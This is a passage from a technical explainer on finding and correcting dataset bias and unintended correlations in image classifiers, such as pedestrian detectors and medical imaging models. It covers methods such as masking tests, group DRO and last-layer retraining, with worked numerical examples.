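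Even a little mutual information can matter. If the crossing agreed with the label in 63% of crops, the mutual information would be only 0.05 bits. In small datasets, chance alone can produce that much, so *Data AUDIT* (2023) includes tests that shuffle the values among the examples and measure how much dependence remains.

A network can exploit an attribute only if it can infer that attribute from the image. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) therefore measure both utility and detectability. Utility is the mutual information between the attribute and the label, adjusted for chance. Detectability is how well a separate network can predict the attribute from the image. Where the label affects what the image looks like, they train that network separately for each label. Otherwise, a network trained to detect crossings in the 10,000 crops could detect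 people instead and be right 95% of the time.

The team audited 25,331 images of skin lesions from ISIC 2019, a public collection, for the task of separating malignant from benign lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
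| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and image size rank highest, probably because they identify the camera or the clinic. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions before the audit, so the network must have inferred the original size from other traces. To estimate the possible loss in performance, they added an artificial marker to the images, trained a model, and tested it with the marker's correlation with the label reversed. At the utilities in the table, the AUC could fall by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the marker was fully visible and the correlation was reversed.

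Skin colour has a utility of zero, so on its own it would not help a model guess the label. This does not show that the collection has enough images of dark skin. High utility and detectability scores are also ambiguous, because a real sign of cancer could score as high as a shortcut. Drenkow and colleagues leave it to medical experts to distinguish the two.

The skin audit excluded images with missing attribute values, although a missing value can itself be a clue. When the team audited 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable potential shortcuts were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

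Checking one attribute at a time can also miss a correlation completely. In the four crops A to D, neither the crossing nor the light has any mutual information with the label. Together they determine it, because pedestrians appear only at crossings by day and only away from crossings at night. To find this, a team would have to test pairs of attributes against the label, and the number of tests grows as the number of cells does.

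### Using guidewords to find missing attributes

These calculations all start from a list of attributes, and a hazard and operability study, with its guidewords, can make that list longer. For the 10,000 crops, it might go like this:

| Guideword | Possible fault | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| No | Nobody pushes a bicycle | Record it as an attribute and count |
| Less | Fewer children than adults at 50 metres | Count by age and distance |
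| Wrong | Labels mark statues as pedestrians | Recheck a sample of labels |
| As well as | A crossing accompanies nearly every pedestrian | Measure mutual information |

The method needs no trained model or recorded attributes, and it can find faults that a count would miss. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that it is laborious, relies on the experts' judgement and gives no numbers. They also describe fault trees, which work back from a failure, such as a missed pedestrian, to possible causes in the data. The team must name the failure first. Failure mode and effects analysis works from individual faults to their effects and may miss interactions. For example, a team might list poor lighting and careless labelling separately and not notice that annotators overlook more people in the dark.

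### Measuring error in each cell

After training, engineers can measure the detector's error in each cell on images they kept out of training, and should report a margin of uncertainty with each result. If the detector misses 10 of 50 people away from crossings, its miss rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. If it misses 190 of 950 people at crossings, the miss rate is also 20%, but the interval is only about 18% to 23%. An engineer who checks 200 cells should also expect about ten of the 95% intervals to exclude the true rate by chance, so the cell with the highest measured error may rank there partly by chance.

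The pattern of errors can help distinguish a gap from an unintended correlation. A shortage of night scenes is likely to produce more missed people and more false alarms at night. A model that relies on crossings to detect people misses people where there is no crossing and raises false alarms at empty crossings. Difficult content can also produce either pattern, so this evidence is not conclusive.

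Some cells also matter more than others. In *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, Feifel (2025) argues for reporting errors by safety relevance, because a car must detect someone crossing directly in front of it more reliably than someone sitting on a distant bench.

### Searching for weak spots without names

Slice discovery looks for groups of similar examples on which a model does badly, even if no recorded attribute defines them. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines such a slice by a margin, ε:

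average loss in the slice > average loss overall + ε.

The examples in a slice must also have enough in common for a person to interpret it. The search needs labelled images from outside the training set, because a deep network often fits its training images almost perfectly and makes few informative errors on them.

Domino, a method from 2022, is typical of the earlier approach, which *HiBug2* (2025) describes as grouping first and naming later. A model such as CLIP converts every image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for images with similar content. Domino groups the images by their embeddings and by the tested model's errors, then labels each group with the closest phrase from a prepared list. It might label one group "people beside parked vans". If the list has no suitable phrase, the label will be misleading even when the group is real.

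HiBug2 first generates visual attributes that suit the task, then searches through their combinations for slices with high error. As *CASPER* (2026) explains, LADDER takes the difference between the average embeddings of correctly and incorrectly classified images and retrieves sentences that match this difference. A language model then turns the sentences into hypotheses about attributes that the team can test.

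*CB-SLICE* (2026) works with models that first predict named concepts and then derive the label from them. It separates slices in which the model gets a concept wrong from slices in which it gets every concept right but the combination is rare. In the first case, a pedestrian detector might fail to recognise a leg. In the second, it might recognise both a person and an empty road but still report that nobody is there. The method needs a set of concepts in advance, so it is less open-ended than clustering.

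Human judgement can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person judges whether selected examples belong to a slice, and the algorithm uses the answers to refine the slice. The experiments use models that classify toxic text.

All these searches pick the worst groups out of many, so part of the excess error may be chance, and engineers should confirm on new images that a slice is weak. The searches also cannot find a weak spot that no test image represents. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) tries to solve this by using a text-to-image model to produce images for each combination of conditions in the ODD. If the classifier fails on these images, someone still has to check that they show what the prompt requested.

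Another approach groups saliency maps, also called attribution maps, instead of errors. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed a map for every image in a class, shrank the maps to a common size and grouped the similar ones. A person then needed to inspect only a few groups. In one group of horse photographs, the maps highlighted a photographer's tag in a corner of the picture. When the team pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier reported a horse. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioner's posture.)

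This method can find shortcuts that produce correct answers, which a search for errors would miss. It works best for cues that stay in one place. A camera's colour balance affects the whole image, so the maps may have no distinctive region to group.

### Removing the object

A masking test hides the object in every image and checks whether a model can still predict the label. If it can, the rest of the image contains usable clues.

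Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, applied the test to melanoma, using 872 images from a teaching atlas and 2,594 from the ISIC archive. They first blacked out the lesion but left its outline, then covered the outline with a rectangle, and finally enlarged the rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, or about 70% of each 299 by 299 image. At each stage they trained and tested new networks on the altered images.

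Hiding the lesion and its outline lowered the scores, but even with 70% of the picture hidden, the networks' AUC on the atlas was above 67%. In another study, 157 German dermatologists scored 67% on 100 complete images. Networks given only black images scored 50%, which is chance level. The effect persisted when the team trained on ISIC and tested on the atlas, which suggests that the two collections share some clues.

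The comparison with dermatologists is weaker than it looks because they judged different images. On the atlas, a simple medical checklist reached 91.7%, probably because the atlas's editors had chosen clear examples for teaching. The 50% from black images is the better baseline. Some medical information may also have remained in the masked images, since the team used a larger rectangle when a lesion did not fit under the standard one, which gave a clue to the size of the biggest lesions. Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues (2020) questioned rectangular masks in *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset*, because the shape of a lesion matters in diagnosis. However, a mask that follows the lesion's outline would reveal its shape, so any mask involves a compromise.

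Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested the practice of taking all COVID-19 images from one collection and the other images from elsewhere. They blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which hid most of the lungs, and trained a network to identify which of four collections it came from. For every pair of collections, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.999. A model could therefore have scored highly at detecting COVID-19 in such data even with most of the lungs hidden.

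They then tried to remove the clue. They trained a network on the COVID-19 images and two of the other collections, then tested whether it could distinguish new COVID-19 images from those in the third collection. The AUC fell to 0.68, 0.62 or 0.36, depending on which collection they had left out. With the lungs hidden, a fair test should give about 0.5. The score of 0.36 also indicates bias, because the network ranked the images in the wrong order more often than chance would. The collection left out in that test consisted of children's X-rays, which looked less like the other ordinary images than the COVID-19 images did.

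The reverse test keeps only the object. Arias-Londoño, Gómez-García and Moro-Velázquez (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence applied to chest X-Ray images*, trained models on more than 79,500 X-rays prepared in three ways. The version restricted to the lungs had the lowest accuracy, 91.5%, but they considered it the easiest to explain. The lower score is consistent with the surroundings having helped, though cropping may also have removed real signs of disease. A good score on the lungs alone would not rule out a shortcut either, since the hospital X-ray study found clues to the source throughout the image.

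To test whether the background predicts people in a pedestrian detector's dataset, engineers could cover each person with a rectangle and train a network to predict which pictures had contained a person. They would have to put similar rectangles in pictures without people, or the network could use the rectangles to tell the pictures apart. Even if the background does predict people, a detector trained on the complete pictures might not rely on it. To find out, engineers would have to test that detector on altered images, for example with a crossing removed and the person left in place.

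### Why a random test split hides both faults

A test set chosen at random from the same dataset has the same gaps and roughly the same correlations, so the crossing rule still scores about 95% on a random fifth of the 10,000 crops. Averaging the accuracy of the four cells equally would lower that score to 50%, because the rule gets every crop wrong in two of them. A random split can therefore expose the correlation, but only if somebody has recorded the crossing.

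Stratified sampling, which Abbaspour and colleagues describe as a common way to split driving data, keeps labels and attributes in the same proportions in each subset. This prevents rare combinations from being left out of the test set by chance, but it also reproduces the correlation between labels and attributes more exactly than random splitting would.

Leakage occurs when training gives a model information that it would not have in use, for instance when near-copies of the training images appear in the test set. The NIH's 112,120 chest X-rays, for example, come from only 30,805 patients. If a patient has four images and researchers randomly assign 80% of all images to the training set, the chance that a test image of that patient has at least one of the other three in the training set is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. The network may then recognise the patient instead of the disease. Kapoor and Narayanan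 (2023) counted at least 294 publications in 17 disciplines affected by various kinds of leakage.

Road datasets have the same problem with places. Abbaspour and colleagues cite research on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two widely used driving datasets, in which cars visited the same locations in the training, validation and test data. A network that draws road maps could partly memorise a junction instead of interpreting new images. When the researchers separated the locations, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about the best network design no longer seemed reliable. Other researchers looked for leakage with perceptual hashes, short codes that stay nearly the same when an image changes slightly. A hash can match two neighbouring frames but may fail to match the same junction seen from another lane.

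The remedy is to split the data by group instead of by image, so all frames from a clip, or all images of a patient, should go on the same side of the split. Holding out an entire town or hospital is a stricter test because it also changes the streets, cameras and working habits. Holding out the most recent recordings tests whether the model still works as conditions change over time, but only for changes that have already happened.

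These splits have limits. If the dataset covers five towns, testing on one of them gives only a single observation about unfamiliar towns, however many images it contains, so engineers should hold out each town in turn. Separating sites also cannot reveal a correlation that they all share, such as people in all five towns gathering at crossings. Splitting by the wrong kind of group may change little. Maguolo and Nanni found no clear benefit from keeping each doctor's uploads together instead of each patient's images.

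### Correlations nobody suspects

Unintended correlations are hardest to find when they involve something that nobody recorded or thought of, because engineers cannot count it or calculate its mutual information with the label. Explanation methods examine the model directly, so they might detect such correlations. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this possibility in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*.

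The team planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background as a cue in one class of images, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To test whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images of other classes. A model counted as defective if this switched its prediction to the class that had the cue in training more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it did so less than 10% of the time. They then compared three types of explanation for defective and normal models: attribution maps, scores for named concepts and rankings of the most influential training images.

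Attribution maps and concept scores could reveal the tag and the stripes to testers who knew what to look for, but they worked less well for the blur. No method could reliably separate the defective models from the normal ones when the testers did not know what to look for and had only images without the cue, since a map of an X-ray without a tag has no tag to highlight. Attribution maps also produced false alarms by marking the cue in models that did not rely on it.

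A study with 200 people gave a similar result. Participants who were not warned about the cues could not identify the defective models with any of the methods. Among those who were warned, only concept scores helped, and only for visible cues. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, so experienced engineers might do better. Adebayo and colleagues recommend using explanations to confirm a suspected cue, on images that contain it.

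*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown correlations. It proposes comparing these methods by how much their explanations differ between models with and without a shortcut. This helps researchers choose a method, but a team with one suspect model has no version without the shortcut to compare it with.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the tag in the horse photographs without having planted it, which is a counterexample to the most pessimistic reading. They had an advantage over the testers in the later study, because their images included the tag and they could compare maps across a whole class. Clustering may therefore work where looking at single maps fails, if the cue is visible and common enough to form a group.

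Feifel prefers to build the explanation into the detector. His network compares parts of the image with learnt representations of body parts, so engineers can check which parts supported a detection. This makes it easier to notice a "pedestrian" without a recognisable head or legs. But someone has to choose and label the body parts for training, and engineers would need other evidence to tell whether a pedestrian crossing in the image had influenced the network's recognition of a leg.

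## Reweighting and resampling the data already collected

When some cells in a dataset contain few examples, engineers can give those examples more weight, which is cheaper than collecting new ones. In the 10,000 invented crops, weights can remove the unintended correlation by changing the proportions between cells. They help less with under-sampling because they cannot add new pedestrians.

### Equal weight for the four cells

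The general rule, called importance weighting, is to weight each crop by the share its cell should have divided by the share the cell has in the data. To give each of the four cells a quarter of the total, a crop gets a weight of 0.25/0.475 = 0.526 in a common cell and 0.25/0.025 = 10 in a thin one.

With these weights, crossings are equally common in crops with and without a pedestrian, so a crossing adds nothing to the log-odds. If body shape agrees with the label in 90% of crops, as assumed earlier, the best classifier now follows body shape.

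| On the original 10,000 crops | Crossing rule | Body-shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Worst-cell accuracy | 0% | 90% |
| People missed at crossings | 0 of 4,750 | 475 of 4,750 |
| People missed elsewhere | 250 of 250 | 25 of 250 |

The balanced classifier misses 500 people, twice as many as the shortcut. If the car only drove where the proportions matched the dataset, and every miss were equally bad, the shortcut would be the better detector. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a similar trade-off for regression models, in which relying on an unintended correlation can improve accuracy on data like the training data. Worst-cell accuracy is more useful if the proportions may change, or if the detector has to find each person wherever they are. The crossing rule has the higher average accuracy only where crossings agree with the label more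 than 90% of the time.

Weighting also makes the result depend on fewer examples. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 10,000² / 52,632 = 1,900.

If losses vary by the same amount within every cell, the weighted average loss is as noisy as a plain average over 1,900 crops. Adding crops from the common cells would hardly help, because even an unlimited supply would raise that number only to 2,000.

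This example needs less reweighting than it takes to give every cell the same total weight. If each thin-cell crop counts r times as much as a common one, the evidence from the crossing shrinks from ln 19 to ln(19/r). Body shape outweighs it once r exceeds 19/9, or about 2.1. At r = 2.2 the best classifier scores 90% in every cell, with an effective sample size of about 9,400. But engineers seldom know how reliable each cue is, so they would have to find such a ratio by trial and error.

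Engineers can apply the weights by multiplying each crop's loss, or by oversampling, which means drawing thin-cell crops more often during training. Balancing the cells this way means drawing each thin-cell crop 19 times as often as a common one, and the repeated copies add no variety. Olga Russakovsky, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Communications of the ACM that this kind of oversampling is not very effective. Subsampling instead keeps 250 crops from each cell and discards the other 9,000. Although this leaves only 1,000 crops, it can work better than weighting in a large network.

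### Minimising the loss in the worst cell

Engineers have to choose fixed weights before they know which cells the model will find hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training instead. Its objective is

min over θ of max over g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L_g is the mean loss in cell g. An equivalent form is

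min over θ of max over q of Σ q_g L_g(θ),

where the weights q_g are non-negative and sum to 1. The two are equal because the worst possible weighting puts everything on the worst cell.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned the second form into an algorithm that repeats three steps:

1. Draw an example from one of the cells and compute its loss.
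2. Multiply that cell's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Adjust the model to reduce the example's loss, by an amount proportional to the cell's weight.

With η = 0.1, a loss of 3 in a cell with few examples raises that cell's weight by 35% before rescaling, while a loss of 0.05 in a cell with many raises its weight by 0.5%. The extra steps add less than 5% to the running time.

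The team built Waterbirds to test the method. Its 4,795 training images show waterbirds and landbirds, mostly on matching backgrounds, and the smallest group has only 56 images, of waterbirds on land. Some later papers print the same counts with the two kinds of bird swapped. The team also trained models to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images show blond men, so a model can use gender as a shortcut.

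On both datasets, equal weights greatly improved worst-cell accuracy, and group DRO improved it a little more. Group DRO's advantage over equal weights was larger on MultiNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. In this dataset, words such as "never" are a shortcut to "contradiction". Worst-cell accuracy was 66.4% with ordinary training, 64.8% with equal weights and 77.7% with group DRO. The fixed weights overemphasised the rarest cell at the expense of the others. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a case with only two data points in which no fixed weights give the min-max solution. This can happen with neural networks because their loss is not convex, so it can have several separate minima.

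### Networks that fit every example

Group DRO needed strong regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalising large parameters or ending training early. With standard settings, the networks classified almost every training image correctly, including those in the rarest cells, but worst-cell accuracy on new CelebA images was 41.1% with either ordinary training or group DRO. On Waterbirds, worst-cell accuracy was 60.0% with ordinary training and 76.9% with group DRO. A much stronger penalty on large parameters raised the group DRO figures to 86.7% on CelebA and 84.6% on Waterbirds.

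Weights lose their effect because they multiply the loss. If the network's loss on a thin-cell crop has fallen to 0.0001, a weight of 10 raises it only to 0.001, which is still almost nothing. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses an exact result for linear classifiers. If a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, training without regularisation moves towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, with or without weights.

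This explains why weights stop helping, but not why the network learns the shortcut. Sagawa and colleagues propose that such models tend to learn the solution that requires memorising fewer examples. In the 10,000 crops, a network that uses the crossing must memorise the 500 exceptions in the thin cells. A network that uses body shape must memorise the 1,000 crops in which body shape does not match the label. The shortcut therefore requires less memorisation, and weights do not change either count.

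Subsampling does change them. Among the 1,000 crops that remain, the crossing rule still has 500 exceptions, but body shape has only 100. The effective sample size did not predict this advantage, because it measures noise in the average loss, and that noise matters less once the network fits every crop.

The experiments are consistent with this account. On CelebA, with weighted training, the narrowest network had a worst-cell error of 25.6%. Wider networks had a lower average error, but their worst-cell error rose above 60%. When the team subsampled the data to equal cells, keeping only 3.4% of it, a large network had a worst-cell error of 15.1%. Its average error, 11.1%, was about the same as the narrow network's 11.3%. The proof covers only a simplified linear model with added noise features, so memorisation is a plausible but unproven explanation for deep networks. *Why does Throwing Away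 Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives another theoretical reason to subsample, which is that balancing reduces the influence of extreme examples when the data have heavy tails.

### Simple balancing and last-layer retraining

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared simple balancing with more complicated methods. They tuned seven methods equally hard on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not. Average worst-cell accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training, 78.4% for sampling equally from each cell, 78.8% for subsampling and 80.5% for group DRO. Most of group DRO's lead came from MultiNLI. Subsampling took 5 minutes per pass through the data, compared with 39 for group DRO. Under weak regularisation, subsampling lost 1.5 points, compared with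 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for equal sampling.

The best equal-sampling runs also partly subsampled the data. On CelebA, the best run stopped after about three passes. The network had probably seen every example in the rare cells many times by then, but Idrissi and colleagues estimate that it had seen only 44% of the examples in the common cells.

Another method retrains only the last layer of a classifier. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer combines the features into a prediction. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that the earlier layers had already learnt to represent the object and that the last layer gave too much weight to the background. They tested this by replacing the backgrounds in Waterbirds with plain grey. A network trained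 on the usual data scored 73.8% in the worst cell on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained on data with no exceptions to the correlation scored 94% on the grey images, compared with 38.4% on ordinary ones.

The remedy is therefore to train the whole network in the ordinary way and then replace only its last layer. Engineers take a small set of images kept out of training, subsample it so that every cell has the same number of images, and use the remaining layers to compute features for each image. They then fit a new last layer to these features, with a penalty that removes features of little use. Kirichenko and colleagues did this with ten random balanced subsets and averaged the results. Retraining the last layer on the original training images worked less well.

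In Shah and colleagues' experiments on simplicity bias, networks ignored the harder of two cues. But on similar images, Kirichenko and colleagues could usually recover the harder cue from a network's features, even when its predictions did not use that cue. Recovery failed when the shortcut perfectly predicted the label and the other cue was much more complex. The Waterbirds networks were also pretrained on ImageNet, which may have given them good features to start with.

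The table compares the worst-cell accuracies that three of the teams reported, with Waterbirds first and CelebA second.

| Method | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | Idrissi and colleagues | Kirichenko and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% / 47.8% | 85.5% / 79.7% | 74.9% / 46.9% |
| Equal weight or sampling | 88.0% / 83.3% | 87.6% / 84.3% | – |
| Subsampling | – | 89.1% / 85.6% | – |
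| Group DRO | 91.4% / 88.9% | 87.1% / 86.9% | – |
| Last-layer retraining | – | – | 92.9% / 88.3% |

The papers report fairly similar results for the balancing methods, but not for ordinary training. On CelebA, Idrissi and colleagues' figure for ordinary training is more than 30 points higher than the other two, probably because they searched more settings and chose the model by its worst-cell accuracy on labelled validation data. Balancing appears to add 40 points over a weak baseline but only about 6 over a strong one. Much of a large reported gain may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline.

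Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of these methods in *Change is Hard*, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. They examined unintended correlations, rare labels, rare attributes and attributes missing from the training data separately. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised worst-cell accuracy by 8.1 points where unintended correlations dominated and by 11.9 points where some labels were rare. It made no difference for rare attributes and slightly reduced accuracy for missing ones. Balancing the data while training the earlier layers raised worst-cell accuracy by 1.1 points for rare attributes.

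These results fit the distinction between the two faults. A shortage of night crops is a rare-attribute problem, for which the network may need better features rather than a different combination of its existing ones. The test put balancing at a disadvantage, though, because the methods had no attribute labels and could balance only the classes. Balancing pedestrians against non-pedestrians would leave night crops at 2% of the data.

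*SAGE* (2026) still lists last-layer retraining and group DRO among the strongest methods. Last-layer retraining has a worst-cell accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, and group DRO has 89.9% and 88.9%. The last-layer retraining figures exactly match those in the 2022 paper, so they were probably taken from it and should not count as a replication.

### When nobody has labelled the cells

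All these methods require engineers to know which examples belong to the thin cells. With Just Train Twice (JTT), engineers look for those examples among a model's mistakes. They first train a model briefly, so that it learns mainly the easiest rule. They then add copies of the examples it got wrong and train a second model on the enlarged dataset. In the 10,000 crops, if the first model learnt exactly the crossing rule, its 500 mistakes would be the two thin cells, and including each of those crops 19 times would balance the data.

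In practice, a brief first run also fails on blurred or wrongly labelled images, and JTT would copy those too. A long first run may leave few mistakes to copy. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) describes two related methods: Learning from Failure, which trains a deliberately biased model and uses it to reweight the training of a second one, and GIC, which infers the cells from the correlation between the attribute and the label.

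Researchers still have to choose when to stop the first run and how many copies to make, usually by using validation data (examples set aside for such decisions) with labels for every cell. In *SAGE*'s comparison, JTT scored 81.1% in CelebA's worst cell with those labels and 40.6% without them. Idrissi and colleagues found that every method they tested lost 10.4 to 24.4 points, averaged across their benchmarks, when they chose models by average validation accuracy instead. If a team has cell labels for some images, Kirichenko and colleagues recommend training on those images as well as using them to choose settings.

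When cell labels are unavailable, Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the model with the best accuracy in its worst class. Across six datasets, worst-cell accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower with this method than when choosing by the true worst cell, and 15.0 points lower when choosing by overall accuracy. The method would fail on the 10,000 crops, where the crossing rule scores 95% on both pedestrians and everything else, and the body-shape rule scores 90% on both. Worst-class accuracy would therefore select the crossing rule, which is the shortcut. The method probably works on CelebA because blond hair is rare there, and a model that fails on blond men also does worse on the blond class. A team whose classes are already balanced should not rely on it.

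*ODP-Bench* (2025) compared methods that estimate accuracy from unlabelled images and found that they failed on datasets with strong unintended correlations, so they are not a safe replacement either. A few hundred crops with crossings marked by hand may therefore be more useful than another training algorithm.

Reweighting also cannot help a cell that has no examples. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares the usual Waterbirds dataset, where 95% of backgrounds match the bird, with a version where all of them do. Accuracy in the worst cell fell from 64.9% to 46.4% with ordinary training and from 79.1% to 61.5% with Learning from Failure.

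Even when a cell has examples, they may be too similar to one another. If all 250 people away from crossings were filmed in summer, giving them a weight of 10 makes summer clothing count ten times as much but adds no examples of winter coats. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tested this problem by changing the contents of the rare cells between training and testing. Most of the methods it compared lost accuracy on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a method called PDE had the highest worst-cell accuracy on the original data, but that accuracy dropped by about 34.7% after the change.

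### Balancing on the wrong variables

Cells can have equal weight and plenty of examples and still leave a correlation in the data. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, studied when this happens, using causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They balanced each dataset with the weights

w = P(Y) P(Z) / P(Y, Z),

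where Y is the label and Z the attribute. This makes Y and Z independent and keeps the overall frequency of each. For the 10,000 crops it gives 0.526 and 10 again, because half the crops have pedestrians and half have crossings.

The team created four tasks with different causal structures, balanced the label against one attribute, and tested the models on data without the unwanted correlations.

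| Causal structure | Task | Accuracy | Worst-cell accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and attribute affect separate parts of the input | Digits with coloured noise above them | 88.0% | 83.6% |
| The input causes the label | Whether readers found an Amazon review helpful | 58.3% | 39.9% |
| A second attribute also correlates with the label | Digits with coloured noise and a green cross | 64.7% | 55.5% |
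| Label and attribute jointly affect one part of the input | Digits with noise whose colour depends on both | 67.2% | 0.0% |

Balancing worked in the first task, where a model trained on the unbalanced data had a worst-cell accuracy of only 38.0%. A simple version of pedestrian detection has the same structure. A busy street makes both people and crossings more likely, but the person and the crossing determine different parts of the image.

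Balancing the data on one attribute can leave a correlation with another. Suppose engineers balance a dataset so that people are equally common at crossings and away from them, but most of the people also appear near traffic lights. The detector can then use the traffic lights as a cue for people. To prevent this, the engineers would have to balance both attributes together, which doubles the number of groups and leaves fewer examples in each.

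In the last task, a single feature depends on both the label and the attribute. For example, people on a crossing tend to appear side-on to the car, while people on the pavement tend to appear from the front or back. Even after engineers balanced the crossings, a detector could learn to treat a side view as a sign of a person and then miss people in other poses. Schrouff and colleagues improved worst-cell accuracy in this task by adding a penalty that made the model's output independent of the attribute within each class.

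The review task is different because balancing can create a dependence that was not there before. Suppose a shop has 1,000 reviews, half on its website and half in its app, and half of the reviews in each place are well written. App readers vote more generously, marking all the well-written reviews and half the others as helpful, while website readers mark half the well-written reviews and none of the others.

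| | Good, app | Bad, app | Good, website | Bad, website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 250 | 125 | 125 | 0 |
| Not helpful | 0 | 125 | 125 | 250 |

The app has 375 reviews voted helpful and 125 voted unhelpful, and the website has the reverse. To balance them, engineers give each review a weight of 2/3 in the larger groups and 2 in the smaller ones. The vote no longer depends on the platform, but good reviews now make up 33% of the app's total weight and 67% of the website's, although quality and platform were independent before the weighting. A model trained with these weights would learn from a false link between quality and platform.

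In such a case, Schrouff and colleagues recommend penalising dependence on the attribute without balancing the data first. On the reviews, the penalty worked well with the original data, but with the balanced data, moderate penalties made the model less stable across different strengths of correlation. The same penalty was harmful in the green cross task, where the model seemed to rely on the cross alone. Choosing between balancing and penalising therefore requires some knowledge of how the data were produced, which can't be learned from counts of labels and attributes.

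### Correcting the predicted probabilities

Balancing can also change how common a label is, which affects the probabilities a model predicts. In CelebA, 15% of the training images show people with blond hair, but subsampling to cells of equal size raises that share to half. Similarly, if engineers trained a pedestrian detector on equal numbers of image crops with and without a person, but only 1% of the crops a car processes on the road contained one, the detector would tend to overestimate the probability that a person is present.

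If people look the same in both settings, and so do crops without people, engineers can correct the model's output with

corrected odds = model's odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [π′/(1 − π′)],

where π is the frequency of pedestrians in use and π′ their frequency in training. This is called prior correction. For more than two classes, engineers multiply each class's probability by its frequency in use, divide by its frequency in training, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1.

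A model output of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. People appeared in 50% of the training crops (odds of 1 to 1) but appear in only 1% of crops from the road (odds of 1 to 99), so the corrected odds are 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, a probability of 8.3%. Counting gives the same answer if the detector is right on 90% of crops with a person and 90% of crops without one. Among 10,000 crops from the road, it would correctly report 90 of the 100 people and raise 990 false alarms, so 90 of its 1,080 reports, or 8.3%, would be right.

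In a related result, Yang and colleagues found that models in their benchmark with higher worst-cell accuracy tended to have lower precision in the class where precision was worst. Precision is the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, so a team that reports only worst-cell accuracy could miss a large increase in false alarms.

The formula corrects only for label frequency. If engineers also changed the share of pedestrians who appear near crossings, the mix of pedestrian images differs between training and use, so the correction is only approximate. Engineers can instead adjust the probabilities using a sample of labelled crops whose proportions match those found on the road.

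Prior correction keeps the same ranking of crops by how likely they are to contain a person, but it gives engineers a probability that they can weigh against how bad each kind of mistake would be. At 8.3%, reporting a pedestrian is the better choice if they consider missing a person more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

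## Collecting more data without adding a new correlation

Weighting the images in a dataset filmed in summer cannot add winter coats, so engineers sometimes have to collect more. In the University of York post, Gauerhof describes how this can become a cycle. A detector often reports trees as pedestrians, so the team adds images of more kinds of tree and retrains it. The team then finds and corrects another wrong pattern, retrains the detector again, and repeats the process.

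The cycle can go on indefinitely because roads contain a great many things that a network could mistake for people, and because a repair can introduce a new fault. Suppose a detector has learnt 1,000 wrong patterns, and each repair adds r new ones on average. The number of repairs needed to remove them all is

1,000 + 1,000r + 1,000r² + … = 1,000 / (1 − r).

If no repair adds a new pattern, the team needs 1,000 repairs. If every second repair adds one, it needs 2,000, and if every repair adds one, it never finishes.

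Adding images of trees can create a new unintended correlation. Suppose 1,000 of the training images contain trees, 900 with a person and 100 without, while half of the other images show a person. Adding 800 images of trees without a person would remove the correlation. If the team adds 8,100 instead, only about 10% of the images with trees show a person, and the detector can learn that a tree means nobody is there. It may then miss people standing under trees. To end the cycle, Gauerhof asks which errors the whole car can tolerate, which a later section discusses.

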